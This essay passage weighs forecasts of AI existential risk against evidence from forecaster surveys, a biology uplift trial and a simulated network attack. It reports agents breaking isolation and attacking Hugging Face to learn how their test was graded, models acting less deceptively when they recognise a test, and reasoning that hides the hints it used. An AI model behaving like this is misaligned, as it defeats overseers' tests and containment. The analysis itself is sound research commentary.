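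Some members of the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed 10 per cent of humanity. A government can wait for such a warning only if the first serious failure is survivable. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the answers do not show whether the panel would have treated that attack as a warning of this kind.

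### Eight weeks of argument

People who disagree about poverty can often name a survey that would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the equivalent for AI. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for about eight weeks and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer.

The worried group, all specialists, ended with a median estimate of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended at 0.12 per cent. Neither side had moved far towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage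 points by only one point.

The two groups disagreed partly about dates and definitions. When the institute asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the worried group put it at 40. The sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected the world to change slowly enough for people to adapt.

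Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown which group to trust about extinction. In a larger tournament in 2022, superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the short-term questions, the institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

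### Whether to use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor an established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasts are feelings expressed as numbers. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because nobody can check whether an estimate of 1 per cent should have been 0.01 per cent. They also think that a democratic government should not impose burdensome restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

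Bareis and colleagues reach a similar view after reviewing 81 academic papers. They argue that such futures can be more or less plausible but that nobody can prove or disprove them, and that calculating their probability gives forecasters authority they have not earned. They also found that almost none of the papers considered what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks that physical limits will slow AI's growth and that claims of runaway intelligence need "extraordinary evidence".

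A common reply is that a government that does nothing also implicitly relies on a probability. Suppose a $10 billion inspection system would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, implies that the system is worth having if *p*, the chance of disaster without it, is above 2 per cent. A government that rejects the system because of its cost is acting as if *p* were lower than that.

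The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the estimates better. If two ministers disagreed about this disaster as much as the sceptics and the worried group did about extinction, the sceptical minister would put *p* at 0.12 per cent and should reject the inspections, while the worried one would put it at 20 per cent and should support them. But they could agree on cheaper measures. A $100 million system for reporting incidents that lowered the risk by a tenth would be worth having if *p* were above 0.1 per cent, so even the sceptical minister should accept it, though only by a small margin. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for measures that make sense under many different estimates.

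The calculation also relies on a guess that inspections would halve the risk. Nobody has measured their effect. The remedy could be wrong even if the danger is real, as in Ethiopia, where the government was right that the soil was eroding but wrong about terraces.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says his estimate of about 50 per cent is not meant to be precise, but reflects several basic disagreements about AI. He wants a pause now because he thinks people won't resolve these disagreements until it is too late to change course. He is right that waiting for agreement is a choice with consequences. But unresolved disagreements do not by themselves make the odds even, just as having no idea whether a lake contains a monster would not justify putting the chance at 50 per cent.

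The demand for extraordinary evidence has a similar weakness, because people often act on dangers they think unlikely. A family buys fire insurance without extraordinary evidence that the house will burn, but the premium is small and the family agrees to pay it. Supporters of a measure should have to prove more as its burden grows and as fewer of the people who bear that burden have agreed to it.

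### Viruses and networks

Parts of the argument can be tested now. One fear is that AI could teach people without scientific training to make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. For up to eight weeks, they all attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the main stages of producing a virus.

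The AI group completed the core sequence of tasks slightly less often than the others, at 5.2 per cent against 6.6 per cent, or about four people against five. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

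The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary person into a virologist in eight weeks. It did not cover trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult stage, and newer models were available before the results came out.

To test whether AI can attack computer networks, AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed the attack. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

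Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95 per cent interval is roughly 7 to 65 per cent), but even one complete attack shows that the model was capable of carrying one out. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

The two sets of results also show how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date. In 2025 statisticians could still usefully compare Indian households with those of 2011, because people needed roughly the same food. Testing one AI model reveals much less about its successor. A developer that cites a test as proof of safety should therefore have to repeat it for each new model. Anyone who cites an old failure as evidence of danger should also have to test again, since the developer may have fixed the fault.

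### The Hugging Face break-in

The biology trial and the simulated attack measured what AI could do when people asked, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from one another and from the outside world. About 700 joined the attack, which was mainly an attempt to find out how the test graded them so that they could outwit it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, and also mentions gaps in the company's testing procedures.

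The break-in contradicts one sceptical argument, that AI systems do only what people tell them to. It also shows that many agents can cooperate on an unauthorised attack against a real company. But one incident does not show how often such attacks occur. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar tests ended without a break-in, and only the developers have those records. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from wanting to harm people. However, many who fear catastrophe expect the damage to come from a system that harms people in pursuit of some other goal.

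### When a model recognises the test

Agents that break into a company to learn how a test works are also a warning to anyone who relies on tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted deceptively less often when they believed they were being tested.

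Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models often pass because they recognise the test. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 70 per cent of the time and safe ones 95 per cent of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8 per cent, while a failure raises it to 40 per cent. Villagers in Guinea also told visiting experts what the experts expected to hear, but Fairhead and Leach could compare the villagers' words with photographs of the trees.

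They could also compare what villagers in different places said, because those people had separate memories. Copies of a model don't have separate memories, and different models learn from much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine-tenths answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The agreement probably reflects shared training more than 241 independent judgements.

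A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also doubtful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic included hints about the right answer in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Messages that agents write to each other while working, like the 70,000 in the Hugging Face case, are better evidence than answers to an interviewer, though a model that suspected monitoring might disguise its messages too.

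### From a break-in to extinction

No experiment has shown that AI could kill everyone, and no safe experiment could. Getting from the findings to extinction requires an inference about systems more capable than any researchers have tested. To cause extinction, a system would have to escape its developer's control, spread faster than people could shut it down, find and use a way to kill everyone, and overcome whatever people did to stop it.

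*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines the part of this chain that warnings often leave out. People live in widely separated places, and some depend much less than others on electricity, banks and governments, so an AI system that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Extinction might also happen without a collapse, for example if an engineered disease killed people while their institutions were still working.

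Small differences of opinion about each step lead to very different conclusions. If a forecaster gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step it is 3 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 0.03 per cent. The forecasts of the sceptics and the worried group cover roughly the same range, so the two groups may not have disagreed wildly about any single step. But a forecaster can also make extinction look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, or by leaving out other routes, such as people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

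The tests and the break-in mainly provide evidence about whether a system could escape and attack computers. They provide much less evidence about whether it could survive a determined effort to shut it down, and almost none about whether it could kill people in every part of the world. The botnet that Amodei fears would need far fewer of these steps, so the present evidence supports concern about catastrophe much more directly than it supports any estimate of extinction.

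### Who holds the records and asks the questions

A researcher with permission and enough money can interview households in Mali. Governments sometimes withhold their findings, as India's did with a national survey of household spending in 2017–18, but other researchers can still ask people what they ate. By contrast, an outsider cannot reconstruct the messages between OpenAI's agents, and METR could study them only because OpenAI allowed it to.

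If an AI company holds the records, critics cannot prove their case without its help, and the fact that it has reported no problems is poor evidence that there were none. Drug companies must test a medicine and give regulators the results before they can sell it. A similar duty would require AI companies to produce evidence, but it would not presume that their models are dangerous. Critics would still have to show that the records justified any further control they wanted.

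People with access to the records would still have to decide what to look for in them. Just as the World Bank chose how to define poverty, AI Impacts chose to combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who counts life under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship as disempowerment may give a higher answer than someone who imagines only machines in charge, and the published percentage doesn't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

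The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to predict when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an order against Anthropic's most advanced models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already on sale.
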